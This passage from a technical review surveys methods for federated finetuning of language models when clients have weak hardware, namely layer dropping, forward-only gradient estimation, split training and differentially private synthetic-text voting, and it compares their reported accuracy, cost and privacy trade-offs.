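Inclusion helped little with IID data but a great deal with non-IID data on two of the three tasks, which fits the exclusion experiments. Some of the gain comes from Fed-pilot's averaging rule, which steadies layers that few clients train in a given round. On CIFAR-100, this rule raised accuracy by 4.2 points with IID data and 6.6 with strongly skewed data. Even with plain averaging, including all clients raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 40.2 to 75.9 per cent with IID data. A gap that large with IID data probably reflects too little training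 as well as too little data.

### Different layers, different objectives

Removing layers can create conflicts between clients whose data are identical. Suppose a model multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the correct output for an input of 1 is 6. The second layer is frozen at w₂ = 2. A client with both layers learns w₁ = 3, but a client without the second layer learns w₁ = 6 because nothing doubles its result. The server averages the two to 4.5, and the full model then outputs 9 instead of 6.

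Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *FedBRICK*, call this structural bias, as opposed to the statistical bias that comes from differences in data. It adds to the drift between clients during local training. In the full model, the gradient for a layer depends on the Jacobians of all later layers. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that describes how a small change in its input changes its output. Leaving out a layer amounts to replacing its Jacobian with the identity matrix I. The error in the gradient is then

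ε = U(I − M)v

where M is the product of the missing Jacobians, v is the gradient of the loss at the model's output, and U stands for the layers that remain. The error is zero if the missing layers would have passed their input on unchanged, and small if they would have changed it only slightly. This may be why a language model can lose a middle layer at so little cost.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the possible errors span a space with as many dimensions as there are missing layers. The proof in effect assumes that each missing layer adds exactly one new direction of error. But a real layer can change its input in many directions, so a single missing layer could distort the gradient in many ways. The number of dimensions also doesn't determine how large the error is. The formula is an approximation, because removing a layer also changes the inputs to all later ones.

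The methods differ in how prone they are to structural bias. Fed-pilot avoids it because every client runs the whole model. In ChainFed, all clients train the same window in the same round, so missing layers do not make their updates conflict, though the substitute losses may still move all the updates away from the real objective. Clients in FedSLM have an approximate version of every layer. FedRA and FedPruner are the most prone to structural bias, since each client trains a different set of layers.

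### Small stand-ins for missing layers

FedBRICK fills each gap with a small module, called a BRICK, that imitates the missing layer. For an input x it computes

E(x) = x + x ⊙ softmax(B₁A₁x) + B₂A₂x

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and the matrices A and B have rank 8, as in LoRA. Each module has about 24,500 values, compared with 7.1 million in the transformer layer that it replaces.

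The server first trains each module to reproduce the output of the layer it replaces, using a small set of public data. A client then inserts modules where it lacks layers and trains them along with its own layers on its private data. In a short second stage, the client trains the modules for the layers it has, using those layers as teachers. Because different clients hold different layers, together they can improve all the modules.

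The main test used DomainNet, a collection of pictures in six styles. Each client had pictures in one style, and the number of layers it could hold depended on that style, so the data were resource-correlated. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a 12-layer vision transformer.

| Style | Layers per client | All clients with 12 layers | FedRA | FedBRICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 12 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 84.3 |
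| Infographics | 10 | 55.2 | 56.6 | 59.8 |
| Paintings | 8 | 80.4 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Quick drawings | 6 | 72.6 | 26.9 | 47.0 |
| Photographs | 5 | 89.5 | 83.4 | 84.7 |
| Sketches | 4 | 78.3 | 64.9 | 68.1 |
| Average | | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.3 |

Every client took part under FedRA, but performance fell mainly for those with few layers. Compared with giving every client the full model, it fell by 1.8 points on clip art, 13.4 on sketches and 45.6 on quick drawings. Quick drawings did far worse than photographs and sketches, whose clients had even fewer layers, so the kind of data also matters. Pretraining probably helps less with quick drawings because they look least like ordinary pictures.

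FedBRICK recovered 44 per cent of the average loss on the vision transformer and 27 per cent on a second network, Mixer. The results varied more when no client could hold the whole model. When every client held four layers, FedBRICK raised the vision transformer from 14.9 to 43.9 per cent, but Mixer only from 14.5 to 17.2 per cent.

The server also needs public data that resemble the clients' data. Zhang and colleagues set aside 5 per cent of each dataset for the server, so it had examples of every style. In a federation of hospitals, the server would need public notes similar to each hospital's, and it is least likely to find them for a hospital with unusual patients.

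FedBRICK's tests covered only images, and the loss may be smaller in language models, which keep their pretrained abilities even when the adapters are poor. In the FedPruner test with a quarter of the memory, LLaMA2-13B scored 41.0 before finetuning, 45.0 with random layers and 48.6 with ordinary LoRA on whole models, so random layers gave about half of the usual gain. FedPruner reached 50.6 with equally small submodels and no public data, which suggests that choosing layers that can stand in for the missing ones may reduce structural bias without extra modules.

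## Training without backpropagation or with the server's help

A weak client can train a full-size adapter on the whole model if it avoids backpropagation, which requires storing activations. Some methods estimate the gradient from forward passes alone. Split training instead moves most of the model and most of the backward pass to the server.

### Estimating a gradient from forward passes

The client shifts all the trained parameters w slightly in a random direction u and measures how the loss L changes. It runs the same text through the model twice, once with the parameters moved forwards along u and once with them moved backwards, and computes

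g = [(L(w + εu) − L(w − εu)) / (2ε)] u

where ε is a small number. The part in square brackets is the slope of the loss along u, and multiplying it by u gives a value for each parameter. This is zeroth-order training, so called because it uses only values of the loss and no derivatives.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the loss is L = w₁² + 2w₂². At w = (1, 1), the true gradient is (2, 4). With ε = 0.1 and u = (1, −1), the losses at w + εu and w − εu are 2.83 and 3.23, so the slope along u is −2 and the gradient estimate is g = (−2, 2). With u = (1, 1), the losses are 3.63 and 2.43, so the slope is 6 and g = (6, 6). Both estimates are poor, and the first has the wrong sign for w₁, but their average equals the true gradient.

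Each estimate is poor because a slope measures the combined effect of all the parameters, and the formula then credits every one of them with it. The more parameters there are, the worse this gets. If the entries of u are +1 or −1 at random and the client averages the estimates from K directions, the expected squared error is

(d − 1) ‖∇L‖² / K

where d is the number of trained parameters and ‖∇L‖² is the squared length of the true gradient. In the example, d is 2 and the squared length is 20, and both estimates do have a squared error of 20. The rank-8 adapter for LLaMA2-7B has about 20 million values, so the squared error from one direction is 20 million times the squared length of the gradient. Training can still make progress, because the errors of many small steps tend to cancel, but it needs more steps.

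### FwdLLM

In *FwdLLM*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) limit the noise by training only adapters or similarly small sets of parameters. They write that the number of directions needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The formula above gives only proportional growth, but even then, perturbing billions of parameters is impractical without very many directions or very small steps.

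In FwdLLM, each client tests a few directions and the server averages the results, so a large federation can test thousands of directions at once. In one test, raising the number of clients from 1 to 500 cut the training time from 564 minutes to 10. Training with backpropagation stopped getting faster beyond about five clients. FwdLLM also uses a one-sided estimate, which compares L(w + εu) with L(w). The client can reuse L(w) for every direction, so N directions take N + 1 forward passes instead of 2N.

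The server decides how many directions each round needs. It splits the incoming estimates into two halves and ends the round once the averages of the two halves are close enough. Early in training, a few directions are enough. In one test, three per client worked best for reaching 80 per cent of the final accuracy, while 50 worked best for reaching 99 per cent.

The server also filters the directions. Most random directions are nearly perpendicular to the gradient and contribute little, so the server keeps those most similar to the previous round's gradient. Keeping a fifth of the directions made training 2.3 times faster. However, filtering biases the estimate towards the previous round's gradient.

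Clients keep testing directions until the server ends the round, so a fast phone can test more of them than a slow one. A phone that is ten times slower has a tenth of the influence unless the server first averages each client's estimates. Asynchronous training has the same imbalance.

Forward passes can run on the neural processors in phones, which generally do not support backpropagation. On a Pixel 7 Pro, a training step for DistilBERT took 6.9 seconds on the main processor, while a forward pass took 0.2 seconds on the neural processor. FwdLLM's speed depends heavily on the neural processor. With ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, FwdLLM took 70 minutes to reach its target accuracy on news classification using the neural processor, but 736 minutes using the main processor. Backpropagation took 86 minutes on the main processor when it trained only the model's bias terms. Xu and colleagues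 simulated the federated training on servers, using speeds measured on real devices.

### Sending seeds instead of weights

A computer generates a random direction from a seed, a short number that fully determines it. The client can therefore send the seed and the slope instead of g, and anyone with the same model can rebuild the update.

FedKSeed, which Qin, Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses this to train all of a model's parameters with less than 18 kilobytes of communication per round. The LLaMA2-7B adapter, by comparison, takes about 40 megabytes at 16 bits. FedKSeed draws its directions from a fixed pool of seeds and adds up the slopes for each seed, so the message stays the same size no matter how many steps the clients take. But each client has to rebuild the current model from the seeds, which Xu and colleagues say takes hundreds of seconds.

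### Exact slopes and divided weights

In the two-point estimate, the curvature of the loss can distort the slope if ε is too large, and rounding errors can obscure the difference between the two losses if ε is too small. *Thinking Forward* (Panchal, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Spry algorithm, which avoids both problems with forward-mode differentiation. As the client computes each layer's output, it also uses the chain rule to compute how fast that output changes along u, so it has the exact slope after a single forward pass. In the example with u = (1, −1), the slope is 2 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = −2. This slope still describes only one direction, so the noise from having many parameters remains.

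Spry reduces this noise by dividing the adapter among the clients, so that each client perturbs and trains only the layers the server assigns to it. This helps when clients take several steps between averages, because each client then follows a less noisy path. For a single step with identical data, it is no more accurate than having every client perturb the whole adapter and averaging the results. Without the division, training failed to converge on RoBERTa-large, whose adapter has 1.15 million values.

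The drawback is that each layer learns from only some clients in a given round. Panchal and colleagues proved that the combined gradient is correct on average if all clients' data come from the same distribution, but becomes biased as their data diverge. If only one weak client has a certain kind of text, that text influences only the layers assigned to that client each round.

### Memory and participation

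A client that runs only forward passes can delete each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. For RoBERTa-large with LoRA, Xu and colleagues measured 5.1 GB of memory use with backpropagation, including 3.8 GB for activations. A forward pass alone used 1.5 GB, nearly all of it for weights.

The savings can be much larger for bigger models. Panchal and colleagues report that finetuning a 4-bit LLaMA2-7B took 33.9 GB of memory with backpropagation and 6.2 GB with Spry. They measured 28 GB of activations, compared with less than 2 GB in the ChainFed profile of the same model. Longer texts may explain the difference. A client that trains on short texts in small batches saves much less memory with these methods.

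In the FedPruner tests, on devices with 3 to 9 GB of memory, FwdLLM raised the participation rate from 60 to 75 per cent for TinyLLaMA and from 15 to 45 per cent for 4-bit LLaMA2-7B. The rate stayed at zero for 4-bit LLaMA2-13B, because the weights alone take 6 GB and have to stay in memory. If memory is spread evenly across devices, a rate of 45 per cent implies that the 7B model needed about 6.3 GB. Xu and colleagues report only 4.0 GB for a 4-bit LLaMA-7B, which would have let more than 80 per cent of the devices take part.

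The extra devices more than made up for the noisier gradients. On LLaMA2-7B, Wu and colleagues measured an average score of 39.4 for FwdLLM, 36.6 for backpropagation on the 15 per cent of devices that could run it, and 40.3 for backpropagation on all devices.

### Accuracy compared with backpropagation

The ChainFed paper is less favourable, putting FwdLLM 10 to 28 points behind ChainFed and FedKSeed 7 to 11 points behind. But ChainFed is a competing method, and the largest gaps include results on a set of newsgroup posts, where FwdLLM did not converge with two of the three models. The table leaves out that dataset and averages accuracy on the other three over IID and non-IID data.

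| Model | Backpropagation, all devices | Backpropagation, able devices only (FedAdapter) | FedKSeed | FwdLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 80.4 | 77.8 | 76.8 | 76.5 |
| BERT | 80.5 | 74.2 | 76.7 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 80.6 | 45.4 | 71.6 | 69.7 |

Both methods were 4 to 11 points less accurate than backpropagation on all devices, but weak clients cannot run backpropagation, so the alternative is to exclude them. Exclusion gave higher accuracy than the noisier gradients with DistilBERT, which many devices could train, but lower accuracy with BERT. With RoBERTa-large, no device could run backpropagation on two of the three datasets, so exclusion would have left no clients to train the model, and the noisier gradients did much better.

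FedKSeed did slightly better than FwdLLM, although the error formula would predict far worse results if FedKSeed trained all parameters here, as it was designed to. The formula describes the error of a single estimate, and the number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to final accuracy.

Reported results for FwdLLM vary widely. On AG News, a set of news articles, its designers reached their target of 88 per cent with RoBERTa-large. Wu and colleagues measured 80.4 per cent with IID data, and Panchal and colleagues, using their own version with non-IID data, measured 76.9 per cent. One possible reason is the number of clients per round, which was 100 to 1,000 in the original tests. With fewer clients, as in a federation of ten hospitals, the server averages fewer directions unless each client tests more.

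In tests by its designers on seven classification tasks with non-IID data, Spry's accuracy was 0.6 to 6.2 points lower than backpropagation's, while FwdLLM's was 8 to 19 points lower. But Spry took longer than backpropagation to converge on the three models with billions of parameters.

### Splitting the model with the server

Split training keeps the exact gradient and divides the model itself between client and server. In SplitLoRA, which Lin, Hu and colleagues proposed in 2024, a training step works roughly like this:

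1. The client runs a batch of text through the first layers and sends the resulting activations to the server.
2. The server runs the remaining layers, computes the loss and carries out the backward pass through its part of the model.
3. The server sends back the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations that it received.
4. The client uses this gradient to finish the backward pass and update the adapters in its own layers.

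From time to time, the server averages the clients' adapters, as in FedAvg.

The client's memory use then depends on how many layers it holds, and hardly at all on the size of the whole model. Geng and colleagues gave each client only the first layer, which cut the memory needed for Gemma 3-1B from about 10 GB to 1.3 GB and let every device in their testbed take part. For LLaMA2-7B, the first layer and the table that converts tokens to vectors would take 1.2 GB at 32 bits, compared with 25 GB for all the weights.

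The amount of data sent depends on how much text is processed. With LLaMA2-7B, each token produces a vector of 4,096 numbers, or 8 kilobytes at 16 bits each, and a gradient of the same size comes back. A round of 82,000 tokens, as in the FedPruner experiments, would send about 670 megabytes each way. At 10 megabits per second, that takes nine minutes in each direction, compared with half a minute for the adapter.

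Split training could suit a hospital that has a good connection but no GPU. Training the whole model on the hospital's ordinary server would take 37 hours for one pass through 10,000 notes. If that server ran only one of the model's 32 layers, its computation would take a little over an hour. Exchanging activations and gradients would add 41 GB of traffic each way, which would take almost two hours in total at 100 megabits per second, or 18 hours at 10 megabits per second.

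A split client also needs a constant connection because it has to wait for the server at every step, whereas an ordinary client can download the adapter, train offline, and upload the result later. The server needs enough GPUs to do most of the computation for all the clients that are training.

### Four methods on real devices

In *EdgeFlowerTune*, Geng and colleagues compared SplitLoRA with three methods that train the whole model on the device. Two use ordinary LoRA, one with FedAvg and the other with FedProx. The third, HeteroLoRA, gives the slower phones adapters of rank 4 instead of 8. All four methods use backpropagation. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the table shows average accuracy over seven tasks and the resources needed to reach 66 per cent on SocialIQA, a test of social common sense.

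| Method | Average accuracy | Time | Traffic | Energy | Memory per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 64.3% | 94.9 h | 94,397 MB | 4,643 kJ | 3.4 GB |
| FedProx | 64.6% | 94.3 h | 94,397 MB | 4,610 kJ | 3.4 GB |
| HeteroLoRA | 63.4% | 29.9 h | 91,404 MB | 1,464 kJ | 2.5 GB |
| SplitLoRA | 63.7% | 1.3 h | 30,962 MB | 66 kJ | 1.1 GB |

The methods differed by little more than one point in accuracy. All of them clearly beat the untuned model (55.1 per cent) and clients that trained alone (59.1 per cent). SplitLoRA was about 70 times faster than FedAvg because a server with two A800 GPUs did most of the computation. The energy figures seem to cover only the client devices, not this server.

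SplitLoRA also sent the least data in this test, but the texts were only 64 tokens long. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, with texts of up to 128 tokens, it sent nearly twice as much data as FedAvg to reach 71 per cent accuracy, but less than FedAvg to reach 78 per cent.

HeteroLoRA used almost 1 GB less memory than FedAvg, which is hard to explain by its smaller adapters. A rank-8 adapter for this model takes less than 0.1 GB, even with its gradients and optimiser values.

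SplitLoRA was the only method that could train Gemma 3-1B across the federation, but it averaged 47.6 per cent with Gemma, compared with 63.7 per cent with Qwen. Qwen is half the size, and every device could train it with any of the four methods. As with DistilBERT and BERT, the choice of model mattered more than the ability to train a bigger one.

### Dropouts, slow phones and weak connections

Geng and colleagues also tested what happens when selected clients drop out. With half of them missing, HeteroLoRA took about twice as long on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a description, as with none missing. FedAvg took 83 per cent longer, and SplitLoRA took 61 per cent longer, at 7.6 hours instead of 4.7. No method lost more than 0.4 points of accuracy, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the models scored only about 34 per cent to begin with, and guessing gives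 25.

SplitLoRA took 4.8 hours both with Jetson boards alone and with an even mixture of boards and phones, while FedAvg took eight times as long with the mixture as with the boards alone. A slow phone that runs only one layer barely delays the other clients, so the server has less reason to set a deadline that excludes it.

Accuracy was also the same for every mix with FedAvg and SplitLoRA. But the benchmark divided each task's data into shards of about equal size, with no stated link to device type, so it measures how weak devices affect resource use but cannot show whether a method preserves the influence of clients with unusual data.

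The results for weak connections are harder to trust. When the wi-fi alternated between full, half and quarter speed every 20 minutes, both FedAvg and SplitLoRA took about 71 per cent longer on HellaSwag. A run would slow down that much if it spent all its time sending data, because the average speed falls to 58 per cent of full speed. That might be true of SplitLoRA, but FedAvg's strong dependence on the type of device shows that it spends much of its time computing, so it should have slowed down less. Geng and colleagues rank SplitLoRA as the most robust method because it lost the fewest hours, but it slowed down by about the same percentage as FedAvg.

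### What activations can reveal

In split training, the client keeps its text but sends the server activations, which may be enough to reconstruct the text. A transformer layer adds a correction to its input, so after one layer each vector still contains much of the information about the original token. The server also knows the pretrained weights and receives the clients' adapters whenever it averages them.

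If the model processes text from left to right, the server could in principle recover the text one token at a time. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so the server can try every token in the vocabulary and keep the one that matches best. It then repeats this for each later position. For a note of 500 tokens and LLaMA2's vocabulary of 32,000, this takes 16 million attempts. A fast GPU could finish in about a minute, since each attempt computes only one layer. Small differences between the client's current adapter and the server's copy would make the matches less exact, but probably not prevent them.

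Training a model to generate text can expose the client's data more directly. The correct answer at each position is the next token, so a server that computes the loss needs the text itself. The client can avoid this by also holding the model's output layer, but that requires more memory and another exchange with the server at each step.

Secure aggregation cannot hide the activations either, because the server has to process each client's activations separately, not just their sum. Clients could add noise to them, but this would reduce accuracy somewhat. The server can sum FwdLLM's updates like ordinary ones, so Xu and colleagues expect it to work with both secure aggregation and differential privacy. For hospitals that cannot share their notes, this compatibility may matter more than SplitLoRA's speed advantage.

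## Letting weak clients vote instead of train

A weak client that cannot train a language model can still compare generated text with its own records. Wang and colleagues, who measured the harm from excluding weak clients in tests on Yelp reviews and PubMed abstracts, built a method on this idea. Strong clients first finetune a text generator, and weak clients then vote for the synthetic records that most resemble their own. The method produces a synthetic dataset rather than a finetuned global model, and the server can train any number of models on that dataset without further work by the clients.

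### Privacy for the generated text

The server sends the generator's output to other organisations, so the generator must not repeat the strong clients' private records. Wang and colleagues rely on differential privacy to prevent this. A randomised procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

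At an epsilon of 1, one record can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from a tiny failure probability δ. At 8, the main setting in these tests, the factor is nearly 3,000. Real leakage may be far smaller than this worst-case limit, but the formal guarantee is weak. It also applies to single records, so if ten notes at a hospital concern the same patient, the epsilon for that patient can be as high as 80.

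When a client releases several private results, their epsilons add up. Each client here uses an epsilon of 2 to report its labels and 6 to either train or vote. Nothing the server computes from these results adds to that total, so it can generate any amount of text.

### Why fewer strong clients mean more noise

Strong clients train with a private version of gradient descent called DP-SGD. Each client computes a separate gradient for each record, shortens any gradient longer than a set length, and adds random noise to their sum. The shortening limits how much one record can change the result, and the noise hides that change.

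Suppose M clients train, and each one's update contains independent noise zᵢ with variance σ². The variance of the noise in their average is

Var((1/M) Σᵢ zᵢ) = (1/M²) × Mσ² = σ²/M

The typical size of the noise is the square root of this, which is σ with one strong client, 0.32σ with ten and 0.1σ with 100. Leaving out 90 of 100 clients therefore more than triples the noise.

*On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports this for sensor data used to classify passing vehicles. Because their data differed, clients could do better by training alone than with FedAvg, but once noise was added, FedAvg could do better. The paper's analysis also implies that the noise in one client's model is inversely proportional to its number of records. All else equal, a PubMed client with 2,250 abstracts would have nearly seven times as much noise as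 a Yelp client with 15,000 reviews. This may help explain why, with 40 per cent of clients strong, noise lowered accuracy from 0.879 to 0.640 for Chemicals and Drugs on PubMed, but only from 0.674 to 0.643 for Yelp ratings.

### From labels to votes

Each record needs a control code, a label or set of labels that the generator reads before the text. For Yelp, the code is the type of business and the star rating. For PubMed, it states which of five medical subjects an abstract covers. Yue, Inan and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy*, had already combined control codes with private finetuning for data held in one place. The generator learns the probability of a text x given its code c, one token at a time:

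p(x | c) = Πₗ p(xₗ | x₁, …, xₗ₋₁, c)

The federated method has four stages:

1. The strong clients finetune the generator together, using DP-SGD for their local training.
2. Every client, strong or weak, counts its records under each code, adds noise to the counts and sends them to the server.
3. The server adds up the counts and generates candidate texts in the same proportions.
4. The weak clients vote on the candidates, and the server keeps a fifth of them. For a final set of 10,000 Yelp reviews, it generates 50,000.

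To vote, a weak client uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that similar texts lie close together. For each of its records, the client gives one vote to each of the K nearest candidates with the same code. It adds noise to the vote totals and sends them to the server, which sums them over clients. The server then samples candidates without replacement, with probabilities proportional to their votes.

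Suppose five candidates, A to E, have the code "restaurant, two stars", a weak client has four such reviews, and K is 2. The first and third reviews each vote for A and C, the second votes for C and D, and the fourth votes for C and E.

| Candidate | Votes | Noise | Noisy votes | Chance of being drawn first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +0.6 | 2.6 | 33% |
| B | 0 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 4% |
| C | 4 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 44% |
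| D | 1 | +0.4 | 1.4 | 18% |
| E | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 3% |

The server keeps one of the five, most likely C. Noise matters less in the Yelp tests than in this example because there are many more votes. With ten strong clients and K = 5, the 90 weak clients cast an average of 135 votes per candidate, and their combined noise is roughly 20 votes.

Voting can correct a generator's skewed output. Suppose 80 of 100 candidates with the same code complain about the service and 20 about the food, but the weak clients' reviews are evenly divided. If each review votes once, a food candidate gets on average four times as many votes as a service candidate. When the server keeps 20 candidates, roughly nine will be about food, compared with four in a random draw. But if the generator had written no food complaints, the food reviews' votes would have gone to the closest service complaints.

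Strong clients do not vote, so the selection within each code depends only on the weak clients' records. When 90 per cent of clients are weak, those records are close to those of the whole federation, but if half the clients were strong, the selection would underrepresent the strong clients' records.

### Gains with similar data

The table shows accuracy with IID data. The two middle columns use an epsilon of 8, and the last shows the generator's accuracy without noise or voting.

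| Task | Strong clients | Without voting | With voting | No noise, no voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp ratings | 1 of 100 | 0.511 | 0.615 | 0.654 |
| Yelp ratings | 10 of 100 | 0.628 | 0.633 | 0.666 |
| Yelp ratings | 40 of 100 | 0.643 | 0.645 | 0.674 |
| PubMed, Chemicals and Drugs | 1 of 20 | 0.622 | 0.803 | 0.667 |
| PubMed, Chemicals and Drugs | 2 of 20 | 0.633 | 0.810 | 0.690 |
| PubMed, Chemicals and Drugs | 8 of 20 | 0.640 | 0.843 | 0.879 |

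On Yelp, voting raised accuracy by ten points when one client trained the generator, but by only half a point when ten did. On PubMed, it added 18 to 20 points for every number of training clients tested. With one strong client, the noisy generator with voting was more accurate than the generator without noise.

One likely reason is that voting removes mislabelled texts. A noisy generator may write an abstract about nursing under a code for chemicals, and real abstracts about chemicals are unlikely to vote for that text. The classifier learned from only 1,000 abstracts, so a few hundred wrong labels would harm it a lot.

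Finetuning by the strong clients did not always improve accuracy. On the task of identifying the type of business in a Yelp review, untuned GPT-2 with voting had an accuracy of 0.736. Finetuning with noise and then voting gave 0.713 with one strong client and 0.725 with ten. Wang and colleagues suggest that noisy finetuning can erase some of what the model learned in pretraining.

For star ratings, however, the untuned model reached only 0.463 with voting, hardly better than always guessing the most common rating. Its candidates all received similar numbers of votes, so the server had little basis for choosing among them. After finetuning, some candidates received far more votes than others.

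For comparison, Yue and colleagues reached 0.666 on Yelp ratings by finetuning GPT-2 on pooled reviews at an epsilon of 4, and 0.733 by training the classifier on real reviews. The federation with ten strong clients and voting reached 0.633 with weaker privacy, but the classifier in the pooled test learned from ten times as many synthetic reviews.

### Gains with skewed data

The next table shows how much voting helped when the ten strong clients on Yelp held only some of the star ratings. These runs used no noise. The last column gives the share of the gap to the IID result (0.666) that voting closed.

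| Ratings held by strong clients | Without voting | With voting | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 5 stars | 0.648 | 0.656 | 47% |
| 3 and 5 stars | 0.575 | 0.602 | 30% |
| 1 and 5 stars | 0.570 | 0.623 | 56% |
| 1 and 3 stars | 0.539 | 0.590 | 40% |

Voting therefore recovered roughly a third to a half of the lost accuracy. A federation could not train this way on private records, because a generator trained without noise might reproduce a strong client's records in the candidates it sends to others. With noise added at an epsilon of 8, voting raised accuracy by 2.7 to 5.2 points when strong clients held two of the ratings. At an epsilon of 4, it raised accuracy by 5.5 to 8.3 points, though from a lower starting point.

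Some of the improvement could have come from generating five times as many texts. Wang and colleagues checked this by keeping a random fifth of the candidates. With one- and five-star reviews and an epsilon of 8, accuracy was 0.562 with random selection, 0.566 with no selection and 0.601 with voting. Two of the five rows for random selection repeat numbers from the IID row, apparently by mistake, but voting was more accurate in the other three.

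A larger pool did help when clients voted on it. For a final set of 5,000 reviews, accuracy on ratings rose from 0.563 with 10,000 candidates to 0.590 with about 30,000. Changing K between 1 and 5 made no consistent difference.

Skew and noise together were much harder to correct than skew alone. When the strong PubMed clients' data covered only Persons and Healthcare, voting raised accuracy for Chemicals and Drugs from 0.570 to 0.684 without noise, close to the IID result of 0.690. With noise, voting raised it only from 0.503 to 0.566, well below the untuned model's 0.646.

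### A stronger generator

These tests used GPT-2 or its larger version. When Wang and colleagues instead used the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Yelp, again at an epsilon of 8, voting made little difference to accuracy.

| Ratings held by strong clients | Gain from voting, GPT-2 | LLaMA without voting | LLaMA with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five (IID) | 0.5 points | 0.668 | 0.677 |
| 1, 3 and 5 stars | 1.5 points | 0.660 | 0.661 |
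| 3 and 5 stars | 2.7 points | 0.652 | 0.662 |
| 1 and 5 stars | 3.5 points | 0.635 | 0.641 |
| 1 and 3 stars | 5.2 points | 0.660 | 0.663 |

F1 improved more in one case, from 0.569 to 0.619 when strong clients held one- and five-star reviews. LLaMA had lost little accuracy to skew, so voting had little room to improve it. Voting may still help a strong generator with clinical notes, but the LLaMA runs covered only Yelp.

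### What voting asks of a weak client

The embedding model has about 125 million parameters, which take up half a gigabyte at 32 bits. The client only runs forward passes. With 15,000 reviews and 50,000 candidates, each 128 tokens long, it would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. A hospital server without a GPU, sustaining 10¹² operations per second, would finish in about 35 minutes.

Phones can do this too. Apple describes a similar system for improving the text features of its email app. Devices whose owners have opted in receive embeddings of synthetic emails, compare them with a small sample of recent real ones, and report the closest match. Apple learns which synthetic emails the devices choose most often, but not which one any particular device chose.

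Labels may be a bigger obstacle than hardware. Every record must be labeled with a code from a list that all clients share, and many hospitals' notes have no such labels. Wang and colleagues treat the list as public and add noise only to the counts. If the clients drew up the list from their own records, an entry for a very rare disease could reveal that one of them had treated it.

In *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoid private labels by using 1,300 topics derived from Wikipedia. A small embedding model assigns each document to the nearest topic, so nobody has to label documents by hand. The list of topics reveals nothing about the clients. But encyclopedia topics may not capture the differences that matter between hospitals, such as how urgent a finding is.

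### Voting without strong clients

If the server uses a public model as the generator, no client has to train. *PrE-Text* (Hou, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a method for phones. Each client votes for the texts nearest to its own in a pool of public or generated samples. The server draws texts in proportion to their votes, then varies them by masking some words and filling the gaps with a language model. The clients then vote on the variations. After several rounds, LLaMA2-7B generates up to two million more texts using the chosen ones as examples, and the server trains the final model on the generated texts.

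PrE-Text's repeated rounds let the candidates move towards the clients' data, whereas Wang and colleagues choose once from a fixed pool. PrE-Text also needs less total noise, because it adds up the votes with secure aggregation, so each client can add just a small share of the required noise. In Wang and colleagues' method, each client adds enough noise to protect its votes without relying on noise from other clients. If their 90 weak clients on Yelp shared the noise instead, the total would be about nine times smaller.

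Hou and colleagues tested PrE-Text with 1,250 clients. The table shows how often DistilGPT2, a small model that fits on a phone, predicted the next token correctly at an epsilon of 1.29. The privacy guarantee covers all of a client's data, which makes it stronger than one that covers only single records.

| Data | No private data | Training on clients (DP-FedAvg) | PrE-Text | No privacy limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
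| Job advertisements | 70.2% | 70.1% | 71.8% | 73.0% |
| Forum posts | 66.1% | 66.3% | 67.2% | 68.4% |
| Short blog posts | 66.9% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Coding questions | 63.3% | 63.6% | 65.0% | 68.0% |

PrE-Text beat private training on the clients in every case and closed between a third and nearly three fifths of the gap between using no private data and using it without a privacy limit. It took 11 rounds instead of 100, and clients did a sixth as much computation per example. But for three of the four datasets, the texts were spread evenly at random across clients, so these results provide little evidence about clients with unusual data.

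### Text that the generator cannot produce

Several rounds of variation help only if the variations can reach the private data. In *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering*, McMillan, Talwar and Zhou (2026) proved that the accuracy of Private Evolution, the general procedure behind PrE-Text, depends on whether the generator tends to produce variations in the direction of the private data. If every variation is further from the data than the text it came from, the procedure keeps the old text and stops improving.

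They also found that when the data form well-separated clusters, randomly sampling texts by votes and keeping the texts with the most votes can both miss a constant fraction of the clusters. Their alternative considers the distances between candidates and provably covers every cluster, but only if each is large enough. The minimum size grows with the square root of the number of records and, ignoring constants, is several hundred out of 10,000 at an epsilon of 1. A hospital with 50 patients of an unusual kind could therefore vote in every round and still have no guarantee that the synthetic data would include anyone like them.

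### Training the generator on the server

Later methods use the clients' feedback to change the generator. *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced POPri, which has LLaMA-3-8B write ten answers to each of 1,800 prompts. Each client scores every answer by its average similarity to the client's data, and the server adds up the noisy scores. For each prompt, the server trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the fifth-best. It repeats this with new answers in each round.

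At an epsilon of 1, DistilGPT2 trained on POPri's texts correctly predicted 68.6 per cent of tokens in abstracts from the biology archive bioRxiv, compared with 66.3 per cent with voting alone, 61.7 with DP-FedAvg and 60.6 without private data. Simply finetuning the generator on the winning texts gave 64.6 per cent, less than voting alone, perhaps because the winners are only the best of a poor selection. POPri moves the computation to the server, which needed almost four GPU-hours per round, compared with about five minutes for voting alone. A client needed only a hundredth of a second on a GPU.

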